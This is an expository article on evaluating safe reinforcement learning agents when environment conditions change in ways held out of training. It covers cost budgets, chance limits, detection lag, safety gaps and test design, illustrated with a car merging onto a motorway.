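# Testing the safety of reinforcement learning agents under unseen changing conditions

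## Safe agents, changing environments and held-out tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent should stay within while it pursues its task. For example, an agent driving a car should keep its distance, and one controlling an insulin pump should not push a patient's blood sugar too low. An agent can stay within these limits throughout training and break them afterwards, because the traffic or the patient differs from anything in training, because conditions change while the agent is acting, or both. To test for this, designers keep some conditions out of training and then count how often the trained agent breaks its limits under those conditions.

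### The agent and its task

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$ and the agent chooses an action $a_t$. The agent then receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end point, often after a fixed number of steps $T$.

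The running example is a car merging onto a motorway, a task Tomashevskiy (2026) used in a driving simulator in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*. The state might hold the positions and speeds of the car and nearby vehicles. The actions include braking, accelerating and changing lane. The reward increases with speed and with a completed merge, and each attempted merge is one episode.

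### Average, chance and hard limits

Near-misses could simply lower the reward. The trouble is that a large enough gain in speed then pays for a near-miss, and nobody has said how many near-misses are too many. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two matters apart. Each step carries a safety cost $c_t \ge 0$ as well as a reward, and the policy has to earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays at or below a budget $d$:

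$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

For the merging car, let the cost be 1 on every time step when the gap to another vehicle is too short, and 0 otherwise. A budget of $d = 1$ then allows one such step per episode on average.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference for the theory. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced a well-known algorithm for the problem, uses a more general form with several cost functions, each with its own limit, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later costs. The discount is easy to overlook when judging a test. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a near-miss at step 200 counts about 0.13 times as much as one at the start, so an agent can stay within a discounted limit of $d$ even when its raw count of violations is well above $d$.

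Much of this formulation's appeal is its convenience. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost has the same structure as expected reward. An algorithm can therefore combine the two into one weighted sum and reuse standard methods. However, the budget doesn't limit how the cost is spread over episodes. Suppose car A follows too closely for exactly one time step in every episode, while car B does so for 20 steps in each of five episodes out of 100 and never in the other 95. Both average one violating step per episode, so both meet the budget of 1.

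A chance limit separates them. It caps the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big(\text{at least one violating step in the episode}\big) \le \delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, car B barely passes and car A fails in every episode. Many robotics requirements take this form, such as a cap on the probability of hitting an obstacle during a run. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that such a requirement is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost.

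The two do have a one-way connection, which Wachi and colleagues state as an inequality. An episode with a violation contains at least one violating step, so, averaging over episodes,

$$\Pr_{\pi}(\text{any violating step}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{number of violating steps}] .$$

An undiscounted budget of 0.05 violating steps per episode therefore guarantees a chance limit of 5%. The reverse does not hold, because car B meets the 5% limit but averages one violating step per episode, twenty times that budget. According to Wachi and colleagues, chance limits over a whole episode are hard to solve directly, and most work uses approximations or adds assumptions, such as linear, known dynamics.

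Some formulations limit the probability of a violation at each time step separately, which is much weaker than it looks. If a car may violate its constraint with probability 1% at each step, and an episode lasts 40 steps, about a third of episodes can contain a violation even if the steps are independent ($1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$). To interpret a figure of "99% safe", a reader needs to know whether it applies to each step or to the whole episode.

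A hard limit requires the cost to stay at or below a threshold at every step, with probability 1, and cars A and B both fail it. To enforce such a limit, engineers often add a shield, a layer that checks the agent's proposed action and replaces or discourages it if it looks unsafe. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks hard, probabilistic and soft constraints by the strength of their guarantees and notes that real systems often mix them. For example, limits on a robot's inputs are typically hard because its actuators have physical maximums, while limits on where it may go can be soft. In this literature, "soft" can mean either a limit that holds on average or a penalty that merely encourages good behaviour. Only the average limit gives a tester a number to check against.

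### Adding the context

Everything so far assumes a single environment with fixed rules for the next state, the reward and the cost. The context $\kappa_t$ is the set of settings that can change those rules, and each rule now takes it as an additional input. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ under context $\kappa$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a, \kappa)$, the reward is $R(s, a, \kappa)$, and the safety cost is $C(s, a, \kappa)$.

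In the merging example, $\kappa_t$ consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise. Density and aggressiveness alter the dynamics. For example, accelerating gently may get the car into a gap among patient drivers, but impatient drivers may close the gap first. Density and aggressiveness can also alter the cost, since a following distance that is adequate behind a steady driver may be too short behind one who brakes hard. Sensor noise degrades the agent's view of the road without changing the road itself. To cover that case, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the context affect the agent's observation as well as the state and reward.

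The safety limit can also change. Wachi and colleagues mention a speed limit that changes during a drive. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines a nonstationary constrained Markov decision process in which every task has its own dynamics, rewards, costs and budget. The context then determines both what counts as safe and how hard it is to stay safe.

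Whether the agent can observe the context makes a large difference. In the original contextual Markov decision process, it could not. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) made dynamics and rewards depend on a "hidden static parameter", using the example of a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender, location or device. Later versions allow either case, and many real problems fall in between. For example, a hospital has a patient's medical history but cannot know in advance how the patient will respond to a drug.

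When the context is hidden, the agent has to infer it from what it observes. The car cannot measure aggressiveness, but it can detect that the last two drivers refused to yield. Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, prove that for a finite set of hidden contexts, the best policy depends on the current state and a belief, which is a probability for each possible context given everything the agent has observed. Two cars in identical positions on the slip road should therefore act differently if one has just detected three drivers cutting in.

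### When the context changes

"Nonstationary" covers at least two situations that need different tests. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) labels these situations inter-episode and intra-episode.

In some changing environments, the context changes between episodes but stays fixed within each one. For example, a driving agent might merge in light traffic on Monday and in heavy traffic on Tuesday. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) models these changes as a chain in which each episode's hidden context depends on the previous episode's, so an agent can learn the pattern and predict the next context.

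In the second case, the context changes within an episode, as when traffic thickens while the car is already halfway into the lane. Ren and colleagues study abrupt switches of this kind. One of their examples is weather that alters visibility and tyre grip during a drive. Another is actuator failure, where a partial loss of power in one motor can overload the others and cause a chain of further failures. Change can also be gradual. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses environments that change continuously over time, whereas changes in the existing literature were often abrupt.

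How much this matters depends on what the agent carries from one episode to the next. A frozen agent neither updates its parameters nor keeps any memory between test episodes, but it can still react within an episode. For example, a policy with short-term memory may notice during the first seconds of a merge that drivers are not yielding, and brake earlier. Kirk and colleagues permit only this adaptation within an episode in what they call zero-shot testing, where the agent gets no training or data from the test environments beforehand.

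An adapting agent updates its parameters between episodes, carries memory across them, or both. Xie and colleagues' agent starts each episode with an estimate of the context based on what it inferred from the previous episode. Coursey and colleagues study agents that keep learning while a simulated running robot loses a leg, gets it back and loses another, with a change every million time steps. Their motivating example is a Mars rover, whose parts will wear out and which will encounter terrain that nobody could reproduce on Earth.

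A frozen agent carries nothing from one episode to the next, so its expected violation rate over a hundred merges is the same whether traffic thickens day by day or the same merges come in shuffled order. Changing the conditions between episodes therefore amounts to running a batch of stationary tests at different traffic densities. For an adapting agent, the order matters a great deal, as does the number of episodes it has already had in the new conditions. Only change within an episode tests how both kinds of agent handle changing conditions.

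Kirk and colleagues make a safety argument for freezing the agent. In high-stakes uses, somebody will probably have to verify or audit the agent, at some expense, and may have to do so again after every update. But a frozen agent cannot adapt over later episodes to a context that its training did not prepare it for. Whether a test should use a frozen agent or one that keeps learning depends mostly on which one its designers intend to deploy.

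### Three test conditions and the safety gap

A typical test of this kind compares three conditions, and Tomashevskiy names them much as follows:

| Condition | What happens to the context | In the merging example |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | It stays fixed throughout the test | Moderate traffic, patient drivers and clear sensors in every merge |
| Seen changing | It changes, with values and patterns of change that training included | Traffic goes from light to heavy between merges, as it did in training |
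| Unseen changing | It changes, with values, patterns of change or both that designers kept out of training and tuning | Drivers turn aggressive in the middle of a merge, which never happened in training |

A fixed context may be one the agent saw in training or a new one, so a stationary result means little unless the tester says which. "Unseen" is also ambiguous. A new traffic density may lie inside the range covered in training (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation), or the densities may all be familiar and only the timing of the change may be new.

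The safety gap puts a number on the difference that novelty makes. Let $v$ be the violation rate, the share of time steps or the share of episodes in which the agent breaks its limit, with the same unit on both sides. Then

$$\text{safety gap} = v_{\text{unseen}} - v_{\text{seen}} .$$

If the car violates its distance limit in 2% of time steps under seen changes and 7% under unseen ones, the gap is 5 percentage points. Both conditions involve change, so the gap mainly reflects the effect of unfamiliarity. Subtracting the stationary rate from the rate under seen changes gives a rough estimate of how much change alone increases violations, provided that the stationary context was also familiar.

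The formula adapts the generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues define as expected reward in the training contexts minus expected reward in the test contexts. The safety gap reverses the order because violations are bad, so a larger positive gap means a worse result in both cases. It also shares the older measure's weaknesses. An agent that acts at random will tend to have a generalisation gap of zero because it does equally badly everywhere, and a car that violates its limit in 30% of time steps in both conditions has a safety gap of zero. The two sets of contexts may also differ in difficulty. Heavy traffic with aggressive drivers might cause more violations even for an agent trained in it, in which case part of the gap comes from the harder driving conditions. Kirk and colleagues recommend the generalisation gap as a supplement to test performance rather than a replacement. It seems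 right to treat the safety gap the same way, by publishing both violation rates and then the difference.

### Where the practice comes from

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, and its designers routinely test it on examples it has not seen. Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt this practice. Much of the field tested agents in the same environments they had trained in, typically Atari video games or robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Kirk and colleagues collect evidence that agents with good scores did badly when researchers adjusted the environment slightly, and often failed when only the random seed that sets the starting position had changed.

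The remedy was to test agents on held-out levels. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI with generated levels, the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels for 25 million time steps and then tests it on the full range of levels. The context here is just the number that produces the level. The score, though, is reward, and the generalisation gap compares reward in training and testing. The available environments also varied states more often than dynamics, which limited their use for safety testing. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the states, mostly layouts, starting positions and the like, and only 19 vary the dynamics, which include road friction and the behaviour of other drivers. Only one environment varies the dynamics alone.

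Research on safe reinforcement learning used costs and budgets but mostly assumed one fixed environment. Coursey and colleagues describe this as the field's general assumption, with a few exceptions. Tomashevskiy (2026), in the survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, agrees, and adds that even where such methods have some robustness to change, it is often unclear how far the original limits still hold during and after a shift. The assumption persists in very recent theory. Mestres and colleagues prove guarantees for one unknown but unchanging set of dynamics, although their experiments transfer policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without retraining.

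Counting violations on held-out levels would only partly combine the two traditions. Kirk and colleagues use a definition of a contextual decision process in which the context stays fixed throughout an episode. A test built strictly on that definition could put the merging car in unfamiliar traffic conditions but could not change those conditions during the merge.

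## Why unseen changing conditions are the harder test

When traffic turns unfamiliar halfway through a merge, several things can go wrong at once. Training may have done almost nothing to make the car safe in that kind of traffic, and its following-distance rule may not suit the new road. The car also needs time to detect the change, and if it is still learning, it may drive less safely in the meantime. Unseen changing conditions are usually the harder test because a stationary test misses most of these problems and a test with familiar changes misses some of them.

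### Limits that hold only on average

An agent that meets its cost budget in training has met it for a particular mix of contexts. Suppose training draws context $k$ with probability $w_k$, and let $J_k(\pi)$ be the expected number of violating steps per episode in that context. The budget then requires

$$\sum_k w_k J_k(\pi) \le d .$$

No $J_k$ is negative, so for a single context this implies only that $J_k(\pi) \le d / w_k$. The limit loosens as $w_k$ shrinks, and a context with zero weight has no limit.

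The budget can place almost no limit on violations in a rare context, even one that appears in training. Suppose heavy traffic accounts for 2% of training merges, each merge lasts 40 steps, and the budget is an average of one violating step per merge. The inequality then limits heavy traffic to an average of 50 violating steps per merge, but a merge has only 40 steps. The car could follow too closely at every step of every heavy-traffic merge and add only 0.8 to the overall average. It would still meet the budget if the other merges averaged no more than about 0.2 violating steps. If half the merges in a later test are in heavy traffic, the same car averages about 20 violating steps per merge.

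In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. The patients differ in how sensitive they are to insulin and how quickly they absorb and clear it, but the agent can't observe these differences directly. An agent can stay within its safety limit on the training patients with doses that suit them and still overdose a more sensitive patient. Kwon and colleagues found that policies that met their limits in training often broke them on new patients.

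Some safety does carry over to contexts that resemble the training ones. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a conditional bound on how much can be lost:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \alpha + K\delta ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the violation probability in the original context, $\delta$ is the distance between the old context and the new one, and $K$ measures how sensitive safety is to the context. The bound requires the dynamics and the safety cost to change at most in proportion to the context. A tester can estimate $\alpha$ from familiar conditions, but estimating $K$ outside the training range would take data from outside that range. For a large enough shift the right-hand side exceeds 1, and the bound rules nothing out. The condition also excludes a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when the context crosses some threshold,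 and thresholds of that kind are common on real roads.

### Safety rules that go out of date

Consider a car travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary vehicle. It covers $v t_r$ metres during its reaction time $t_r$ and then brakes to a stop. If the friction coefficient between tyres and road is $\mu$ and gravitational acceleration is $g$, its total stopping distance on a level road is

$$s = v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g} .$$

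At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, the car travels 25 m before it starts to brake. On a road with good grip, $\mu = 0.7$, braking adds 45.5 m, for a total of 70.5 m. On a slippery road with $\mu = 0.3$, braking adds 106 m, for a total of 131 m. A rule that requires a gap of at least 75 m is therefore safe on the first road but not on the second, where the car would still be travelling at about 18 m/s when it reached the obstacle. The rule is unsafe when $\mu$ is below about 0.64.

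This failure may not appear in the test results. Suppose the tester counts a violation whenever the gap is shorter than 75 m. A car that always keeps an 80 m gap will have no violations on either road, so its safety gap is zero, even though 80 m is 51 m too short to be safe on the slippery road. The violation rate can reflect this danger only if the cost function accounts for friction.

Tomashevskiy's survey gives a similar example, in which engineers choose a speed limit of 40 miles per hour in a testing environment. That speed may be too fast off-road or in snow, and it can also be dangerous on a highway with a higher speed limit. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the assumption that such a limit stays valid after deployment as a key limitation of existing methods. In his work on adaptive constraints, Tomashevskiy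 separates the goal from the rule that implements it. Avoiding collisions remains the goal on every road, but the following distance that achieves it depends on the context.

A designer could instead choose a rule for the worst road. A gap of 131 m would be safe for any friction of 0.3 or more, but in dense traffic the car might never find one and so never merge. The same gap would be too short on ice with a friction of 0.1, where the stopping distance is about 344 m. A worst-case rule covers only the worst case its designer thought of, and an unseen condition may be worse.

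### Violations during the detection lag

Even a car with the right rule for every road has to work out which road it is on. Suppose the context changes every $D$ time steps, and the car needs $L$ steps after each change before it responds safely. During this detection lag it violates its limit in a fraction $p_L$ of time steps. For the rest of the time it does so in a fraction $p_0$, the rate that a stationary test would measure. The expected number of violations between one change and the next is then $L p_L + (D - L) p_0$, and dividing by $D$ gives the overall rate:

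$$\text{rate} = p_0 + \frac{L}{D}\,(p_L - p_0) .$$

The formula applies when $L$ is no longer than $D$. If changes come faster than the car can respond, the car is always in the lag and its violation rate is $p_L$.

With $p_0 = 0.1\%$, $p_L = 20\%$, a lag of 10 steps and a change every 200 steps, the violation rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate in a stationary test. The lag takes up only 5% of the time but accounts for about 91% of the violations. The other rows below change only the length of the lag or $p_L$.

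| Situation | Lag $L$ (steps) | Violation rate during the lag $p_L$ | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change of context | 0 | – | 0.1% |
| Change detected after 10 steps | 10 | 20% | 1.1% |
| Change detected after 20 steps | 20 | 20% | 2.1% |
| Detected after 20 steps, with more danger in the meantime | 20 | 40% | 4.1% |
| No safe response before the next change | 200 | 20% | 20% |

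Familiar changes also cause a lag, but an unfamiliar change can make it longer, because the car hasn't learned to recognise the signs, and more dangerous, because the old behaviour suits the new context less well. If the 10-step lag is for the seen condition and the 20-step lag is for the unseen one, slower detection alone produces a safety gap of about one percentage point. A test with a fixed context would reveal neither lag if the car had already adapted to that context.

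A designer can shorten the lag, but this usually causes more false alarms. Suppose patient drivers refuse to yield in 20% of encounters and aggressive drivers in 70%, and the car flags traffic as aggressive after two refusals in a row. The car then needs about 3.5 encounters on average to detect aggressive traffic, and it raises a false alarm about once every 30 encounters with patient drivers. If it waits for three refusals in a row, false alarms fall to about one every 155 encounters, but detection takes about 6.4 encounters on average. *DARLING* (2026), which adds change detection to a standard learning algorithm, also divides its detector's errors into false alarms and late detections.

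The designer tuned that rule for two kinds of driver. If unseen drivers refuse in 40% of encounters, a run of three refusals takes about 24 encounters on average to appear, which is probably longer than the merge lasts. This is a case of interpolation, because 40% lies between the two familiar rates, and many people would expect interpolation to be easier. A milder change is usually harder to detect but also less dangerous, and the overall rate depends on both.

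The car's behaviour during the lag depends on the method. In the method from *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023), the agent follows the best policy for the old conditions until a statistical test detects a change, and then starts learning a new model. According to the same paper, an external sensor can sometimes detect the change. For example, a thermometer might warn of ice before the tyres lose grip, but it wouldn't help detect aggressive drivers.

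Some changes do not show up in the agent's data. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a fault in a part that the current policy does not use. Until the agent uses that part, the faulty system and the healthy one produce the same distribution of observations, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot reveal the fault. For example, a merging car's brakes might lose half their power while it cruises in light traffic. The first evidence of the fault may come when a driver cuts in and the car has to brake hard. A tester who weakened the brakes, recorded 100 smooth merges in light traffic and reported no violations would have learned very little about whether the car is safe with weak brakes.

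In Nguyen and Huynh's solution, the agent tests its parts with a limited number of diagnostic actions before it knows its next task. It can then fall back on a designated backup policy for any task it cannot certify. *DARLING* also probes for changes at intervals. Such experiments are safer for a robot in a laboratory than for a car on a slip road, where a sudden brake test would endanger the vehicles behind.

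Published evidence that violations cluster after changes is weaker than the argument for it. Tomashevskiy's paper on adjustment speed describes bursts of unsafe behaviour before the agent adapts, and tests for them in the merging task with an unprotected baseline agent. The violation rate was nearly the same in the first 1,000 steps after a change (0.0690) as between steps 3,000 and 5,000 (0.0698). However, the context had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so it changed every two steps on average, and each window contained hundreds of changes. If the lag is longer than two steps, the formula predicts no difference between the windows. A test for clustering needs enough time between changes for the agent to recover.

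### Contexts outside the detector's training

The detector in the last examples was slow, but a detector can also be wrong and stay wrong. Suppose the car maintains a belief over two contexts, patient drivers and aggressive drivers, with the refusal rates given above. It then enters traffic in which drivers yield as readily as patient ones but often brake hard without warning. If the car started with equal probabilities for the two contexts, then after ten encounters with two refusals it will put the probability of patient traffic at 99.5%. The calculation is correct, but it only compares the two known contexts, and neither describes these drivers. The car will therefore keep the short following distance that suits patient traffic.

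*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) studies robots that must infer their context from indirect measurements, such as a temperature reading that suggests whether a road is frozen. Baumann and Schön note that classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that existing guarantees typically limit the classification error averaged over all possible inputs. The error on one unusual input can be far larger than this average, which is the same problem that average cost budgets have. The paper's method instead bounds the error at each input. When the uncertainty is too great, the robot runs an experiment with a policy known to be safe and compares the result with stored data from earlier contexts. This comparison can in principle reveal that no earlier context matches, which a belief over known contexts cannot do.

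The method needs a policy that is safe with high probability in every context, because the robot has to use it before it knows which context it is in. A designer can reasonably assume that a policy is this safe across a list of known contexts, but would have to accept without evidence that it is also safe in a context nobody has listed.

Predicting the context has similar limits. For his adaptive-constraints experiments, Tomashevskiy built a predictor that counts how often each context has followed each other one, with a bias towards no change. It works well when traffic follows familiar patterns, but it has no counts for a context that has never occurred, and it will tend to be late in predicting a familiar context that arrives in an unfamiliar order. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that constraints may not match the real safety requirements when changes fall outside what the predictor can represent.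 His detector also reads the current context from the simulator, so these experiments largely leave out the difficulty of inferring it.

A shield that relies on a learned model inherits that model's errors. Kwon and colleagues' shield forecasts a patient's blood glucose for each candidate action and discourages actions whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL. The clinical limit is 70, and the difference leaves a margin for prediction error. Suppose the forecast for an unusual patient is 15 mg/dL too high. An action with a predicted low of 82 then passes the check, and the patient's glucose falls to 67. Whether the margin is large enough depends on how well the designers estimated the error, which they can measure only on patients they have data for.

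Prediction errors also tend to be largest in unsafe states, where they matter most. In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that their model's predictions were less accurate in unsafe states because unsafe events are rare in training data. Prioritizing the unsafe records during training improved those predictions without affecting the rest. This remedy requires unsafe records, and none are available from an unseen context before the test.

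Meta-learning methods train on a range of contexts to learn how to adapt quickly to a new one, but even they can struggle with contexts unlike those in training. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) reports that its own method outperformed meta-learning methods, particularly in such contexts.

### Unsafe actions while the agent adapts

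An adapting agent can eventually learn about a context that its training left out, but only by acting there and learning from its early mistakes. In many applications, those mistakes would be unacceptable. Kwon and colleagues note that adapting to a new task often takes a lot of interaction and may break safety limits, and that ethical constraints rule out retraining by trial and error on patients.

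The safety mechanism itself may also need time to adjust. Many algorithms for constrained problems, including one called PPO-Lag that Coursey and colleagues tested, subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight $\lambda$. After each batch of experience, a typical rule updates the weight according to how far the measured cost $\hat{J}_C$ is from the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big) .$$

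Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose $\eta = 0.05$, the budget is one violating step per merge, and a new kind of traffic raises the average to 11. The weight then rises by 0.5 per update. If the car starts with a weight of 1 and needs a weight of 3 to drive safely, it needs at least four updates, or 200 merges at 50 merges per update. The agent can therefore meet its budget in the long run and still drive dangerously when conditions first change.

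Adaptation can also erase what the agent learned before, a risk that a frozen agent does not face. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, arises because a neural network uses the same parameters in every context. An update that improves merging in heavy traffic may alter how the car behaves in fog, so when fog returns, the car may drive less cautiously than it did before.

One common defence, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to parameters that mattered in earlier tasks. If $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ after an earlier task, the penalty is proportional to

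$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 ,$$

where $F_i$ measures how strongly the agent's action probabilities in that task depended on the parameter. Safety cost plays no part in the standard formula. The penalty therefore preserves the agent's old behaviour whether or not that behaviour was safe. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) reports that an agent with this defence forgot less than one trained with constrained policy optimization but violated its safety limit heavily.

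Forgetting can cause violations even when the safety limit stays the same. Coursey and colleagues gave a robot arm a series of household tasks with a coffee mug in the way, and always measured safety by the mug's tilt. Violations by the agent trained with constrained policy optimization jumped when the task changed, and again when the same task returned. If a test of an adapting agent ends as soon as the agent has recovered from a change, it can't show whether the agent still keeps to old limits when familiar conditions return.

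### Steady reward, worse safety

Rare events have little effect on an average. Suppose a merge without a violation earns 40 points, a merge with one earns 20, and the share of merges with a violation rises from 1% to 5%. Average reward falls from 39.8 to 39.0, or about 2%, even though violations have become five times as common. If the reward per merge has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the averages of two samples of 100 merges has a standard error of about 0.7, so the drop of 0.8 would be hard to tell from noise.

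Safety violations need not reduce reward. A car that squeezes into short gaps merges sooner. In Coursey and colleagues' mug experiment, the agent whose violations rose sharply earned more reward than the safer agent.

This can mislead the agent as well as the tester. An agent that detects a new context by watching for a fall in reward will get no signal if reward holds steady, so its detection lag grows. A designer who selects the model with the best reward under changing conditions may select one that takes more risks. The definition of safety can also hide the problem. Tomashevskiy's survey describes an early algorithm for changing environments in which a policy is safe if it improves performance, which leaves out every limit that performance doesn't reflect.

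In his paper on adjustment speed, Tomashevskiy also writes that a policy may become unsafe before its long-run performance noticeably degrades. He offers this as motivation and does not fully analyze task performance, so the paper is not evidence for the claim. The arithmetic and the mug experiment support it better.

### When unseen conditions are easier

None of this guarantees that an agent will do worse in unseen conditions. The held-out traffic may, for example, be thinner than the training traffic. The agent may be slower to recognise thin traffic and still violate its safety limits less often, because there are fewer vehicles to get too close to.

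The detection-lag formula shows how this can hide a weakness. In the seen condition above, the lag was 10 steps, $p_L$ was 20%, and the overall rate was 1.1%. Suppose the unseen condition doubles the lag to 20 steps, but the thin traffic reduces $p_L$ to 5%. The overall rate is then about 0.6%, and the safety gap is about −0.5 percentage points. A reader who saw only the gap might conclude that the agent copes well with unfamiliar changes, even though it takes twice as long to respond to them as it did in the seen condition.

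Caution can also remove the gap, and so can incompetence. Baumann and Schön mention a mobile robot that barely moves, so it is safe on any surface but earns almost no reward. Coursey and colleagues point out that when the limit is a maximum speed, "a poor policy usually does not violate safety", because a robot that runs badly rarely runs too fast. In their damaged-cheetah task, an agent that learned by replaying old experience had less than a tenth of the total cost of an ordinary agent, but earned only about a quarter of the reward. If an unfamiliar injury leaves a robot hardly able to run, its violation rate may well fall.

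Distance from the training conditions is only sometimes a good measure of difficulty, as Chen and colleagues show. They first trained agents with one fixed setting of the environment, then let them adapt to a range of settings around it, and mapped where violations occurred. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, with varying pole lengths and masses. Most violations occurred in the corners of the range, furthest from the original setting. In the other, a robot arm had to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient. There, most violations occurred when the patient's head moved forward quickly, towards the arm. The head stayed still in the original setting, so moving backwards at the same speed is just as far from that setting, but it takes the head out of the robot's way.

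Unseen conditions are therefore those held out of training, and they may or may not be harder than the seen ones. A tester has to measure difficulty separately, for example by training another agent in the held-out conditions and counting its violations there. The car described earlier violates its limit in 2% of time steps under seen changes and 7% under unseen ones. If an otherwise identical car that trained in the unseen conditions still has a 6% violation rate there, most of the five-point gap comes from harder traffic. If its rate is 2%, the gap comes from unfamiliarity, because the traffic is no harder for a car that has trained in it.

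## Designing the stationary, seen and unseen conditions

Whether a held-out test is informative depends largely on choices the designer makes before training an agent. The designer writes down the claim, lists what may change, chooses which conditions to compare, and picks the values to keep out of training. The designer then needs to check that safe driving is possible in the held-out conditions, since a car can fail in them simply because no driver could have been safe there.

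### Writing the claim

A safety claim can be tested only if its limit, range of conditions and kind of change are specified. "The car is safe in changing traffic" specifies none of these. A testable claim would be that a frozen agent, trained at traffic densities of 10 to 30 vehicles per kilometre, breaks its following-distance limit in at most 5% of time steps when density jumps once during a merge to between 30 and 45.

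In that sentence, the two ranges separate the seen values from the unseen ones, and the single jump sets the pattern of change.

The claim also determines how many conditions the test needs. One condition is enough to check the 5% threshold, but finding out why the car fails takes several. If the designers of an insulin agent claim only that it is safe for new patients whose sensitivity stays constant, they can test it with fixed contexts. That claim doesn't cover a patient whose sensitivity changes during an illness.

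For an adapting agent, the claim should state when the limit starts to apply. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, require the expected cost $J_k$ of every test episode $k$ in a new environment to stay within the budget $\delta$:

$$J_k \le \delta \quad \text{for all } k = 1, \dots, K .$$

This is much stricter than a budget on the average cost. Suppose an agent's costs over five episodes are 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2. The average is 10, so the agent meets an average budget of 10, even though its first episode costs three times that.

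### What may change

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation toolkit for changing environments, classifies problems by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether it knows the new value. A safety test also needs a stated range and frequency for the changes.

The context can affect dynamics, costs or observations, and a change to each can call for a different safe response. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of over sixty tasks in which the user can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. An altered action counts as a change of dynamics here because the same command has a different effect.

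Random noise is a stationary condition as long as the noise level stays fixed, though it is easy to misclassify as a changing one. If a new sensor error is drawn from the same distribution at every step, the context is the noise level, so it stays fixed even though the readings vary.

Gu and colleagues also tested two safe learning algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a walking robot with noise in either its actions or the cost it observed. CRPO quickly got worse, while PCRPO did better with noise than without it. The same noise was present in training, so these were seen conditions and can't be used to measure a safety gap. When a test disturbs the observed cost, the tester should still count violations using the true cost, because a faulty sensor can make a dangerous agent look safe.

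The designer should give the range of change in physical units and explain why it might occur in deployment. In one NS-Gym test, a cart has to balance a pole whose mass rises from 0.1 to 1.0 or 1.5. This tenfold or fifteenfold increase is useful for finding where a controller fails, but would need some justification as a forecast of conditions in deployment.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, a set of robot-control tasks with eight schedules for changing a physical setting. The table below illustrates six of them with invented traffic densities and omits the downward versions of drift and cycle. It adds a single abrupt jump, which NS-Gym also uses.

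| Schedule | Density at six successive updates |
|---|---|
| Constant | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Uniform random draws | 31, 12, 38, 17, 25, 40 |
| Random walk | 20, 23, 21, 24, 22, 19 |
| Upward drift | 10, 14, 21, 25, 33, 38 |
| Upward cycle | 10, 20, 30, 40, 10, 20 |
| Saw wave | 10, 20, 30, 40, 30, 20 |
| Single jump | 20, 20, 20, 40, 40, 40 |

The upward cycle and the saw wave use the same values, but only the cycle contains a sudden drop from 40 to 10. A car that handles gradual change may pass the saw-wave test but fail the cycle test.

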